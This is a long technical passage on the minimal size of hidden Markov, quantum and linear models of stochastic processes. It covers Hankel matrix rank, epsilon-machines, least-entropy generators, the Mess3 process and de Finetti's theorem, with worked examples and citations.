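The Hankel matrix has a row for every past string u and a column for every future string v, and its entry is the probability of u followed by v. Here is a corner of it for the 0.7 chain:

| Past | empty | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
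| 00 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.1715 | 0.0735 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.0315 | 0.0135 |

Only the last symbol affects the future, so the row for any non-empty past is a multiple of the row for its last symbol. For example, the row for 00 is 0.7 times the row for 0, and the row for 01 is 0.3 times the row for 1. The row for the empty past is the sum of the rows for 0 and 1. Every row is therefore a linear combination of the rows for 0 and 1, and since neither of these is a multiple of the other, the infinite matrix has rank two.

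The dimension of a linear realization can't be smaller than the rank of the Hankel matrix. Let A(u) be the product of the matrices for the symbols in u. In a realization of dimension d, the Hankel entry for u and v is (ν · A(u)) · (A(v) · ω), a product of a row and a column with d entries each. The Hankel matrix is then the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. A hidden Markov model is a linear realization whose dimension is its number of hidden states, so it needs at least as many states as this rank, which the predictive law alone determines.

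Fox and Rubin (1968), in *Functions of Processes with Markovian States*, used ranks to guide their model of Boston weather records, which sorted the sky into four categories by how much of it was covered. Certain matrices of observed frequencies had rank approximately two, so they fitted a model with two hidden states for each category, eight in all, and reported that it matched the data very well.

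### From a rank factorization to a model

A model whose dimension equals the rank always exists when the rank is finite, and we can compute it from the matrix. Let r be the rank, and choose r pasts and r futures for which the corresponding block B of the Hankel matrix is invertible. For the 0.7 chain, the empty string and 0 will do for both lists:

B = [1  0.5; 0.5  0.35]

For each symbol x, let Bₓ be the block for the same pasts and futures with x inserted between them:

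B₀ = [0.5  0.35; 0.35  0.245]  and  B₁ = [0.5  0.15; 0.15  0.045]

Now write B as a product PF of two r × r matrices, which is called a rank factorization. Any such factorization gives a linear realization with

A(x) = P⁻¹ · Bₓ · F⁻¹

If the empty string comes first in both lists, ν is the first row of P and ω is the first column of F. The simplest choice takes P to be the identity matrix and F to be B. For the 0.7 chain this gives ν = (1, 0), a column ω with entries 1 and 0.5, and

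A(0) = [0  1; 0  0.7]  and  A(1) = [1  −1; 0.3  −0.3]

To find the probability of 11, we multiply ν by A(1) to get (1, −1), multiply by A(1) again to get (0.7, −0.7), and multiply by ω to get 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. This is the right answer, although some of the intermediate numbers are negative.

To see why the method works, take P to be the identity. The vector ν · A(u) then contains the coefficients that express row u of the Hankel matrix in terms of the chosen rows. For the past 1 it is (1, −1), because the row for 1 is the row for the empty string minus the row for 0. These coefficients can be updated one symbol at a time because the entry for past ux and future v equals the entry for past u and future xv. So if row u is a combination of the chosen rows, row ux is the same combination of the rows for the chosen pasts followed by x. The matrix A(x) expresses those rows in terms of the chosen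 ones. Multiplying ν · A(u) by ω gives the entry of row u in the first column, which is the probability of u.

Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022) state in *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* that a process has a finite linear realization if and only if its Hankel matrix has finite rank. According to Monràs and Winter (2014), in *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes*, strings of length 2r − 1 are enough to compute the smallest realization. For the 0.7 chain that length is three, the same as the longest strings in the calculation above, 000 and 010.

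### Which features of the model the law determines

The predictive vector after a history u is ν · A(u) divided by the probability of u. The probability of every future string is a fixed linear function of this vector. In a hidden Markov model it is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. Here are the predictive vectors of the 0.7 chain in four realizations:

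| Realization | At the start | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is the identity | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| F is the identity | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.3) |
| Hidden Markov model with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Hidden Markov model with a = 1, b = 0.3 | (2/7, 5/7) | (4/7, 3/7) | (0, 1) |

When F is the identity, the second entry is the probability that the next symbol is 0. In every row of the table, the vector at the start is exactly halfway between the other two.

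All these realizations are the same model in different coordinates. To prove this in general, suppose that two realizations of dimension r generate the same law, and put a prime on everything that belongs to the second one. Let P be the matrix whose rows are ν · A(u) for the chosen pasts, and F the matrix whose columns are A(v) · ω for the chosen futures. Then

B = PF = P′F′

Because B is invertible, P, F, P′ and F′ are too. Define S = P′⁻¹P, so that P′ = PS⁻¹ and F′ = SF. The blocks with a symbol inserted must also agree:

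P · A(x) · F = Bₓ = P′ · A′(x) · F′ = P · S⁻¹ · A′(x) · S · F

Cancelling P on the left and F on the right gives

A′(x) = S · A(x) · S⁻¹

Comparing the first rows and columns of the blocks in the same way gives ν′ = ν · S⁻¹ and ω′ = S · ω. This is the transformation that turns one hidden Markov model into another, except that S can now be any invertible matrix, even one that produces negative entries.

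The law therefore determines everything that an invertible change of coordinates does not change. This includes the rank and every linear relation among predictive vectors, such as one being the average of two others. It also includes the eigenvalues of each A(x) and of the sum of these matrices. The eigenvalues of the sum are 1 and 0.4 for all four realizations in the table. The law does not determine the lengths of predictive vectors or the angles between them, because S can stretch the space in one direction and not in another. It also does not determine which axes represent the hidden states.

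When a model has more states than the rank, a fixed linear map still takes each belief state to the predictive vector, but the belief state may not be recoverable from that vector. For example, a model of a fair coin can have a hidden state that records the last toss. Its belief state is (1, 0) after heads and (0, 1) after tails, but the distribution over future tosses is the same in both cases, so the rank is one.

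### Why a hidden Markov model may need more states than the rank

The matrix B always gives a linear realization of dimension r, but sometimes no change of coordinates removes all the negative entries. Take a source with four symbols, N, E, S and W. At each step it repeats its last symbol or moves to the next one clockwise, each with probability 1/2. Averaging the predictions after N and S gives every symbol probability 1/4, and so does averaging the predictions after E and W. Only three of the four predictions are therefore linearly independent, so the rank is three.

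No hidden Markov model with three states can generate this source. Each symbol can follow itself, so for each symbol there must be a hidden state that the model can enter when it emits the symbol and from which it can emit the symbol again. If N and E shared such a state, the model could emit E and then N, which the source never does. For any two of the symbols, at least one order never occurs, so no two can share such a state, and the four symbols require four different states.

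The predictions for the next symbol lie in a plane, and the part of the plane where no probability is negative is a square. The square's corners are the source's four predictions. In a three-state model, every prediction is a mixture of the predictions made from the three states, so it lies inside the triangle with those three predictions as corners. That triangle would have to fit inside the square and also contain all four of the square's corners, which is impossible.

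Monràs and Winter give the general condition, which they attribute to Dharmadhikari. Predictive vectors can be treated as points in space. A finite hidden Markov model exists if and only if some region with finitely many corners contains the starting point, every point in the region gives every future a non-negative probability, and points in the region stay there when a new symbol arrives. The corners are the hidden states. When the model emits a symbol, each corner moves to a mixture of corners, and the weights of the mixture are the transition probabilities. If the region can have curved sides, the condition only requires that the linear realization never assign a string a negative probability.

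*Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (Dharmadhikari, 1963) gives an early example of a gap between rank and the number of states needed. It considers chains in which each state shows a fixed symbol. The number of states is at least Σn(ε), because each n(ε) is a rank that can't exceed the number of states showing ε. Dharmadhikari constructed a process for which this sum is finite, but which no chain with that many states can generate. He also proved that if distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent, that many states are enough when one records only every m-th symbol, for any sufficiently large m.

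### A process of rank four with no finite hidden Markov model

Sometimes no finite number of states is enough. Fox and Rubin gave the first example in their 1968 paper, and Fanizza and colleagues derive an explicit linear realization for it. The source emits *a*, then a run of *b*'s, then another *a*, and so on. The length of each run is independent of the others. A run has length ℓ, for ℓ of at least one, with probability

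λ^ℓ · sin²(ℓθ/2)

where λ is at most ½ and θ is a fixed angle. The remaining probability goes to runs of length zero, which leave two *a*'s side by side. For λ = ½ and θ = 1 radian, runs of four, five, six, seven and eight *b*'s have probabilities of about 0.0517, 0.0112, 0.0003, 0.0010 and 0.0022. Long runs become rarer overall, but there is a dip near every multiple of 2π, or about 6.28 symbols.

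The rank is only four. Since sin²(ℓθ/2) equals (1 − cos ℓθ)/2, the future of a run that has already lasted n symbols depends on λⁿ, λⁿ cos nθ and λⁿ sin nθ. Another *b* changes these three numbers linearly, and a fourth coordinate handles the moment just after an *a*. In the coordinates that Fanizza and colleagues use, the matrix for *b* is

A(b) = λ · [0  0  0  0; 0  1  0  0; 0  0  cos θ  sin θ; 0  0  −sin θ  cos θ]

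The matrix for *a* has rank one, because every *a* returns the source to the same condition.

Each *b* rotates the last two coordinates by θ, so A(b) has eigenvalues λ, λe^{iθ} and λe^{−iθ}. All three have the same magnitude, so the oscillation never fades relative to the overall decline. In a hidden Markov model of the process, the matrix for *b* would need these eigenvalues too and, once we remove states that the model never enters, no larger ones. That matrix has no negative entries, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, an eigenvalue can match the largest one in magnitude only if its angle is a rational fraction of a full turn. This is because such an eigenvalue comes from a group of states that the model visits in a fixed cycle with a whole number of steps. If θ/π is irrational, as it is for θ = 1, no finite hidden Markov model of the process exists.

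If the angle is rational, finite models exist but can be very large. Ohta (2020), in *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition*, gives one with m + 1 states for θ = 2π/m. The model draws a length below m and counts down from it. At the end of each count, it starts another m *b*'s with probability λ^m. By the eigenvalue argument, every model needs at least m states, because the cycle's length must be divisible by m. With m = 100, the rank is still four, but every hidden Markov model has at least 100 states.

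Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni (1970), in *Some Regular and Non-regular Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, extended Fox and Rubin's example to a class of processes. Some processes in the class have a finite hidden Markov model, but any such model needs more than Σn(ε) states. They also proved that if an exchangeable process (one where reordering a string's symbols doesn't change its probability) has a finite hidden Markov model, it has one with exactly Σn(ε) states.

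Like every predictive law, these processes have hidden Markov models with infinitely many states. For the Fox–Rubin process, the hidden state only needs to record the number of *b*'s still to come. In a sequel, Fox and Rubin dropped the requirement for finitely many corners and obtained models with countably many hidden states.

The impossibility also concerns only exact equality. With λ = ½, runs of more than 20 *b*'s have a total probability of less than one in a million, so a counter with 21 states is a very good approximation. Fanizza and colleagues studied versions with random noise added, for which the eigenvalue argument no longer rules out finite models. If finite models exist at every angle, the number of states in the largest must grow at least as fast as one over the square root of the noise level as the noise goes to zero. They say the question of how many states an approximate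 model needs has yet to be formalized and studied.

### Classical, quantum and general models

The memory of a hidden Markov model is an ordinary random variable. A quantum memory can also generate sequences if we measure it at every step and record the outcome. Each measurement changes the memory's state. For a memory with d levels, this state is described by a d × d matrix, called a density matrix, which takes d² real numbers to specify. The probabilities of outcomes are linear in these numbers, so a quantum model is a linear realization of dimension at most d². There are therefore three classes of processes with finite memory: those with a hidden Markov model, those with a quantum model and those with any linear realization. Each class strictly contains the one before it.

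Monràs and Winter showed that some quantum models have no hidden Markov equivalent. Their example uses a qubit, a quantum memory with two levels. At each step, the qubit is measured with probability one half. Otherwise it rotates by a fixed angle about one of three axes, chosen at random, and the output records the axis. The qubit's state can be represented as a point in a ball. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, repeated rotations come arbitrarily close to every possible rotation of the ball. A region that contains all the resulting points and maps into itself under every rotation can't have corners.

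The Fox–Rubin process also belongs to the quantum class. Fanizza and colleagues found a quantum model for it with a three-level memory, even when no finite hidden Markov model exists. They then constructed processes that no finite quantum model can generate. One of these has three symbols and rank three. Two of the symbols move the predictive vector in opposite directions along an exponential curve, and the third resets it. The ratio of the two step sizes is irrational, so the vector can reach a dense set of points on the curve. Only one region has all the required properties, and its edge is an exponential curve. In a finite quantum model, the corresponding region is defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities, which cannot produce that edge.

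These results are about the mathematical form of a memory, and they don't imply that the source of a sequence is a quantum system. If someone fits a linear realization and can't find a way to make its entries positive, the source may still have a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, or a finite one with more states than the rank.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

Riechers and Elliott, who have also studied neural networks trained on such processes, give a test that works across all three classes. It extends a theorem in a 1997 thesis by Upper. For each model, one first compiles a list of pasts and a list of futures that together capture everything in the model's memory that can affect its output. The two models have the same law if and only if they agree on three sets of probabilities for the combined lists:

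- each future from the start
- each future after each past
- each future after each past followed by any one symbol

These are the numbers needed to build the smallest linear realization, so models that agree on them have the same one.

Two quantum models have the same law if they give the same probability to every string of length 2d² − 1, where d is the larger of their numbers of levels. For two qubit models, that length is seven. The result also covers comparisons with hidden Markov models, whose number of states takes the place of d². For a qubit model and a nine-state hidden Markov model, the larger value is nine, so it is enough to compare all strings of 17 symbols.

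Riechers and Elliott also define a canonical linear realization. They fix an order for the symbols and use it to choose the lists of pasts and futures, which removes the freedom to change coordinates. For the 0.7 chain, their recipe gives the following matrix for the symbol 1:

[1  −0.5; 0.6  −0.3]

The canonical realization has negative entries even though the chain has many ordinary two-state models. It is useful for comparing laws, but its coordinates depend on a convention about the order of symbols, so they are not evidence about the source's hidden states.

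The rank also limits how small a quantum model can be. A quantum model with d levels has at most d² dimensions, so d must be at least the square root of the rank. One source that attains this bound has four symbols and picks each symbol with equal probability from the three that differ from the last. Its rank is four, so a hidden Markov model needs at least four states, but Riechers and Elliott show that a qubit is enough. They also describe a process for which the smallest hidden Markov, quantum and linear models all have dimension four. In the qubit model of the first source, the density matrices still span four dimensions, because the memory states never span fewer dimensions than the rank.

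### When the smallest model is easy to compute

*Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2014) analyses the standard algorithm for finding the smallest linear realization. The algorithm factorizes the Hankel block for all pasts and futures of length n by singular value decomposition, which also gives the block's rank. It then computes the matrices A(x) much as we did above. The block must be large enough to have the rank of the whole Hankel matrix, but its size grows exponentially with n.

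For almost all hidden Markov models, a small n suffices. With k states and d symbols, the block needs at least k different pasts to reach rank k, so dⁿ must be at least k. Huang and colleagues prove that, outside a set of measure zero, n need only be a fixed multiple of log_d(k), so the algorithm's running time is polynomial in k and d. They also checked every case with 2 ≤ d ≤ k < 3000 and found that log_d(k), rounded up, was enough. For ten states and two symbols, this gives n = 4, and the algorithm uses strings of 2n + 1 = 9 symbols, whereas the theorem of Allman and colleagues requires strings of 19.

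The algorithm also works with probabilities estimated from data, but it can need a large amount of data. Huang and colleagues' bound on the number of sample sequences is proportional to 1/σ⁸, where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the block, so halving σ multiplies the bound by 256. σ is small when one dimension of the memory has little effect on the output. The rank may therefore be very hard to estimate from data even when it is identifiable from the exact law.

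Their theorem also implies that, for almost all hidden Markov models, the rank equals the number of states, so models that need more states than the rank are exceptional. For example, if the source with symbols N, E, S and W repeats itself with probability 0.51 instead of one half, its rank rises to four, the number of states it needs. But whether such processes are exceptional again depends on the class considered. If we fix λ in the Fox–Rubin process and vary the angle, the process has rank four and no finite hidden Markov model for all angles except a set of measure zero.

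The exceptional models also include some that are hard to learn. Huang and colleagues describe a source that emits a series of random bits, then a noisy bit that reports the parity of all but one of them (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). The position of the omitted bit is unknown. The noisy bit is independent of the earlier bits unless one knows every bit included in the parity, so one can't identify the omitted bit from short strings. The strings must be about as long as the series, whose length is proportional to the number of states, so the Hankel block is exponentially large in the number of states. Earlier work they cite shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can learn every hidden Markov model efficiently.

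Huang and colleagues report that no general algorithm can decide whether a given process has a finite linear realization. Monràs and Winter note that the same is true of deciding whether a given linear realization ever assigns a string a negative probability. In 2014 they described the problem of finding a hidden Markov model from the smallest linear realization as open in general, with unknown computational complexity. Dharmadhikari's condition specifies the region to look for but provides no method for finding it.

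Huang and colleagues find the smallest hidden Markov model in almost all cases, using Kruskal's uniqueness result for decompositions of three-way tables. Ohta points out that their method fails when each hidden state always emits one particular symbol. Huang and colleagues had claimed that states with identical emission distributions can be merged, but this is false in general, as the four-state chains with two states per symbol also show. When the rank of such a model is smaller than its number of states, the three-way table has a shorter decomposition, which corresponds to a linear realization and may have negative entries. Ohta concludes that finding the smallest number of hidden states for these models is still an unsolved problem.

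## The smallest model for predicting and the smallest for generating

The smallest linear realization is unique up to a change of coordinates, but its entries may be negative, so it doesn't identify a set of hidden states. We could instead choose the simplest hidden Markov model that generates the law. Whether this gives a single model depends on how we measure simplicity and on whether the model has to predict sequences or only generate them.

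### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

A predictor needs to remember only what affects the future. Two histories are in the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future. In the 0.7 chain, the histories ending in 0 form one causal state and those ending in 1 form another. A fair coin has a single causal state, because past flips don't affect future ones.

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. To see why, suppose that histories h and h′ are in the same causal state and that the symbol x follows both. For any future v,

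P(v | hx) = P(xv | h) / P(x | h)

Both probabilities on the right are the same for h and h′, so hx and h′x also share a causal state. A model is called unifilar if its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. The epsilon-machine is the unifilar model whose states are the causal states.

No memory that is a function of the history and gives correct predictions has fewer states than the epsilon-machine. If two histories lead to the same state of such a memory, their futures have the same probabilities, so the histories share a causal state. The memory can therefore split causal states but can't combine them. If it has the same finite number of states as the epsilon-machine, the two models differ only in the names of their states. *Computational Mechanics* adds that they may also classify some histories differently if the total probability of those histories is zero.

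In some unifilar models the state also depends on an unknown starting state. For example, a model of a coin might record whether the number of tails so far is even or odd, which doesn't help predict the next toss. *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (Loomis and Crutchfield, 2018) shows that merging states with identical futures turns any finite unifilar model of this kind into the epsilon-machine.

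We can measure a model's memory by its number of states or by its state entropy, −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ, where πᵢ is the long-run probability of state i. The entropy is low when the model spends most of its time in a few states. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the epsilon-machine is the only unifilar model that minimizes either quantity. Loomis and Crutchfield prove that it also minimizes every Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes both of these, so the choice among these measures doesn't affect which unifilar model is smallest. The epsilon-machine's state entropy is called the statistical complexity, and many researchers treat it as a property of the process itself.

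### Generators that need less memory

A model that only generates sequences need not be unifilar. The 0.7 chain is a perturbed coin with p = 0.3, where p is the probability of switching to the other symbol instead of repeating the last one. For any p strictly between 0 and 1 other than ½, there are two equally common causal states, so the epsilon-machine has a state entropy of one bit. At p = ½ the process is a fair coin and the entropy is zero. At p = 0.4999 the sequence is almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, but exact prediction still requires one bit of state entropy.

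Löhr's three-state model was an attempt to avoid this cost by leaving most of the work to a state that tosses a fair coin. For p below ½, its always-0, coin-tossing and always-1 states have probabilities

½ − p,  2p  and  ½ − p

At p = 0.45 the state probabilities are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and the state entropy is about 0.57 bits. The model has more states than the epsilon-machine but lower entropy. Ruebeck and colleagues report that its entropy is lower for p between about 0.386 and 0.5. At p = 0.3 its entropy is 1.37 bits, which is higher than the epsilon-machine's.

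They then found that a two-state generator does better still. For p below ½, the two-state models again form a square, in which state A emits 0 with probability a of at least 1 − p, and state B emits 0 with probability b of at most p. Half of all symbols are 0s, so the proportion of time in A must be

(½ − b) / (a − b)

A two-state model has the least entropy when this proportion is as far from ½ as possible. That happens at two corners of the square, one with a = 1 and b = p, the other with a = 1 − p and b = 0. Onggadinata, Tanggara and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories*, give the state probabilities as (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p) and 1/(2 − 2p). The table compares the models' entropies in bits:

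| Model | p = 0.3 | p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-machine, two states | 1 | 1 |
| Löhr's model, three states | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| Best two-state generator | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Excess entropy | 0.12 | 0.007 |

The excess entropy is the amount of information that the past and future share. No hidden Markov model can have a state entropy below it, because the state must carry all of that information. Ruebeck and colleagues also argue that no larger model has a lower state entropy than the two-state generator. A theorem from information theory limits the least-entropy model to at most three states, and they say that an existing proof can be adapted to exclude three, though they don't give the details.

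The generator for p = 0.45 has low entropy because it is in state B ten-elevenths of the time. After a 1, it always enters B, which emits 0 with probability 0.45. After a 0, it enters A with probability 2/11 and B otherwise, and A always emits 0. Another 0 therefore follows with probability 2/11 + 9/11 × 0.45 = 0.55, as required. When the generator is in A, the next symbol is already fixed, but this cannot be inferred from the past sequence. Information about the future that the state contains but the past does not is called oracular. Ruebeck and colleagues note that a least-entropy generator always contains some oracular information unless it is the epsilon-machine.

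A predictor can't benefit from this saving because it has access only to the symbols. Someone who predicts with the two-state generator has to track a probability distribution over its states. The probability of A is 2/11 after a 0 and zero after a 1. These two distributions occur equally often and correspond exactly to the two causal states, so storing the current one takes one bit, the same as before.

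For some processes, the smallest model for predicting is also the smallest for generating. Gmeiner (2018) shows in *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* that a finite epsilon-machine's entropy exceeds the excess entropy exactly when two different causal states can emit the same symbol and move to the same next state. This happens in the perturbed coin, where emitting a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before. It doesn't happen in the Even Process, where 1s come only in runs of even length. In such cases the epsilon-machine is also the least-entropy generator, and Riechers and Elliott note that no quantum model improves on it.

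### Two generators that tie

Minimizing entropy doesn't always select one generator. The two best corners for the 0.7 chain are mirror images: one has a state that always emits 0, and the other has a state that always emits 1. Ruebeck and colleagues describe a similar tie in a chain that switches symbol with probability ¾ after either symbol. Both of its best generators have states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and hence an entropy of 0.92 bits:

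| Generator | Rarer state | Commoner state |
|---|---|---|
| First | Emits 0, then moves to the commoner state | Emits 0 with probability ¼ and stays; emits 1 and stays with probability ¼; emits 1 and moves with probability ½ |
| Second | Emits 1, then moves to the commoner state | Emits 1 with probability ¼ and stays; emits 0 and stays with probability ¼; emits 0 and moves with probability ½ |

Renaming the hidden states can't turn one of these into the other, because only the first has a state that always emits 0.

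This tie doesn't depend on the symmetry between the symbols. If the chain switches with probability 0.8 after a 0 and 0.7 after a 1, the two best generators still have state probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Each generator is the other run backwards, and both produce the chain because a stationary chain with two symbols has the same statistics in both directions. They have the same state probabilities because running a model backwards doesn't change how often it is in each state.

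### Few generating states and infinitely many causal states

The perturbed coin has as many causal states as its best generator has states, but some processes with a finite generator have infinitely many causal states. Onggadinata and colleagues discuss one, the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which has two hidden states. In one version, state A always emits 0, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to A, also with equal probability. After a 1, the source must be in A. After n further 0s, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability that it emits a 1 next is n/(2n + 2). This probability is different for every n, so there are infinitely many causal states, one for each number of 0s since the last 1. Long runs of 0s are rare, so the epsilon-machine's entropy is still finite, at about 2.71 bits, compared with one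 bit for the two-state generator.

Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Marzen and Crutchfield for it. At each step the state stays the same with probability y = 1 − 2x and moves to each of the others with probability x. The token then names the new state with probability α and each of the other two states with probability β = (1 − α)/2. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the matrix for token 0 as

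T(0) = [αy  βx  βx; αx  βy  βx; αx  βx  βy]

and the matrices for the other tokens follow by symmetry. The experiments in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), which looked for beliefs about these states inside trained networks, used α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. The state then stays the same 90% of the time, and the token names it correctly 85% of the time.

These are the beliefs of an observer who knows the model and sees only the tokens:

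| Tokens so far | Belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674 |
| 00 | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756 |
| 000 | 0.988, 0.006, 0.006 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504 |
| 20 | 0.593, 0.052, 0.355 | 0.504 |

During a run of 0s, the belief in state 0 keeps rising towards 0.989 without reaching it, so there are infinitely many beliefs. The probability that the next token is i is about 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in state i, so different beliefs always give different predictions, and each belief is a separate causal state. For example, the histories 10 and 20 give the same probability for token 0 but different probabilities for tokens 1 and 2. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes the set of causal states as uncountable.

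Belief states and causal states aren't always the same. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) includes a model with uncountably many belief states whose output is a sequence of biased coin flips. All of these states give the same predictions, so the process has one causal state. To find the causal states from an arbitrary model, we have to merge belief states that give the same probabilities for future outputs.

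Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, say that hidden Markov models typically generate processes with finite excess entropy but infinite statistical complexity. Exact prediction would then take unlimited memory, but approximate prediction can take little. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study models whose hidden transition probabilities are all positive. They round the belief about the hidden state after each token and show that on the order of log(1/ε) bits are enough to estimate the log-probability of any future event to within ε. The rounding errors don't build up, because each new token reduces the influence of earlier beliefs.

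Generating a long text can take more memory than answering questions about it. A unifilar generator with K states has at most K different next-token distributions at each step, and the resulting errors add up. For models with two hidden states, Feng and Meng show that keeping the total error over T tokens below ε requires memory proportional to log(T/ε). The dependence on T disappears if the generator can keep a private hidden state, because it then uses its approximate belief only once, to draw that state, before running the original hidden chain. The dependence also disappears if the permitted error is set per token, as when researchers compare language models by average loss.

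### What each measure of simplicity selects

These examples give different answers to the question of which model is simplest:

| What we minimize | Perturbed coin with p = 0.45 | Mess3 with α = 0.85, x = 0.05 | Is the choice unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden states | Two | Three | Usually not |
| State entropy | 0.44 bits | Less than 1.58 bits | Not always |
| Linear dimension | Two | Three | Yes, up to a change of coordinates |
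| States or entropy, among unifilar models | Two states, one bit | Uncountably many states | Yes |

Minimizing the number of states still leaves the whole square of models for the perturbed coin. For Mess3, whose matrices have only positive entries, it leaves a family with six free parameters. Minimizing state entropy narrows the choice, but Onggadinata and colleagues say there is no systematic way to find the generator with the lowest entropy and that researchers know it only for selected processes. This generator can also differ from the one with the fewest states, according to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017).

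Minimizing entropy also rules out the usual model of Mess3. The symmetry that makes this model easy to describe also makes its three states equally common, so their entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three states. Almost any small change of coordinates makes some states more common than others and so lowers the entropy.

The criteria also can't simply be combined. Linear realizations can assign negative "probabilities" to their states, and Onggadinata and colleagues found that an entropy defined for such models can then be zero or negative. Loomis and Crutchfield show that some processes have no single smallest quantum model, because which model is smallest depends on the measure of memory.

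Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, reach a similar conclusion about simulated environments for testing AI agents. They prove that every environment model whose state an agent could calculate in real time reduces to a single canonical form, the epsilon-machine's counterpart for processes that respond to actions. Allowing negative numbers in a model can save memory, but it makes the states harder to interpret. No model is best in every respect, so they recommend choosing one to suit its purpose.

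The number of states needed for prediction can also depend on the direction of time. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) describes a process with finitely many recurrent causal states (ones it keeps returning to) when read forwards and infinitely many when read backwards. Any finite generator can be run in reverse with the same number of states, so the smallest generator is the same size in both directions.

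### Must a predictor learn the simplest structure?

If a predictor carries all its information about the past in a memory, and its predictions for every future are exact, then histories with different distributions over futures must leave it in different memory states. The causal state is therefore a function of the memory, whatever the source was and however the network works. This supports part of the argument that a network must have learned the simplest structure behind the data if it predicts the source perfectly and its training favours simple solutions.

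The result sets a minimum on what a predictor must store, but a predictor may store much more. Feng and Meng count a stored record of past tokens as part of the memory. A predictor with a complete record satisfies the theorem trivially, since every causal state is a function of the history. Discarding the extra information does not improve accuracy, so the argument needs separate evidence that training discards it.

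An appeal to simplicity also needs evidence about which kind of simplicity training favours. Ruebeck and colleagues point out that penalizing models for their state entropy will never favour the epsilon-machine over a generator with less entropy, whereas penalizing the number of states might. Grassberger (2017), in *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*, proposes that statisticians choose models of time series by minimizing the complexity of forecasting, but a network's training need not follow that rule. For a network that stores numbers in a vector, linear dimension may be a more natural measure than the number of states. For example, exact prediction of Mess3 involves uncountably many beliefs, but each is a list of three probabilities.

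A preference for simplicity can conflict with exact prediction. At p = 0.45, the best predictor of the perturbed coin needs one bit of memory, which lowers its average loss by only 0.007 bits per symbol compared with always predicting a fair coin. Even a slight penalty on memory could cause training to discard that bit.

Even if a network did learn the epsilon-machine exactly, this wouldn't reveal the source. For Mess3, we would find a continuum of causal states, although the source has only three hidden states. Looking for the smallest generator wouldn't recover the source either, because many three-state models generate the same sequences and the one that produced the data doesn't have the least entropy.

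## When document topics can be recovered from word probabilities

In Mess3 the hidden state can change at every token, whereas a document latent keeps one value for the whole document. In the basic topic model, that value is the topic, and each token is drawn independently from the topic's word distribution. The distribution over documents is therefore exchangeable, meaning that reordering a document's tokens doesn't change its probability. Bruno de Finetti proved a converse, that if documents can be any length and their distribution is exchangeable, it can be written as a mixture over topics in exactly one way.

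### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose that a predictive law covers documents of every length and is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem states that there is a probability distribution μ over token distributions p such that, for every n,

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁) · p(x₂) ⋯ p(xₙ) dμ(p)

Here p is the document's latent variable and μ is the mixing measure. With finitely many topics, the integral is a sum over topics, with each term weighted by how common that topic is.

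Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, state the theorem together with a law of large numbers that explains why μ is unique. As a document grows, the proportion of each token approaches a limit. The limits form a token distribution, which varies from document to document, and μ describes how it varies. The predictive law determines the distribution of these proportions at every document length, so it also determines μ.

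We can check whether a law is exchangeable from its next-token probabilities. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient: predictions depend only on how often each token has occurred so far, and the next two tokens are as likely in one order as in the other. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after heads and 0.5 after tails violates the second condition, because heads-tails has probability 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 and tails-heads has probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

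The theorem can fail if documents have a maximum length. As we saw, the source that emits only *ab* and *ba*, each half the time, is exchangeable, but no mixture of topics matches it. We also can't extend it to an exchangeable source of three tokens. The first two tokens would always differ, so exchangeability would require every pair to differ, but if each of the three tokens is *a* or *b*, at least two must be the same.

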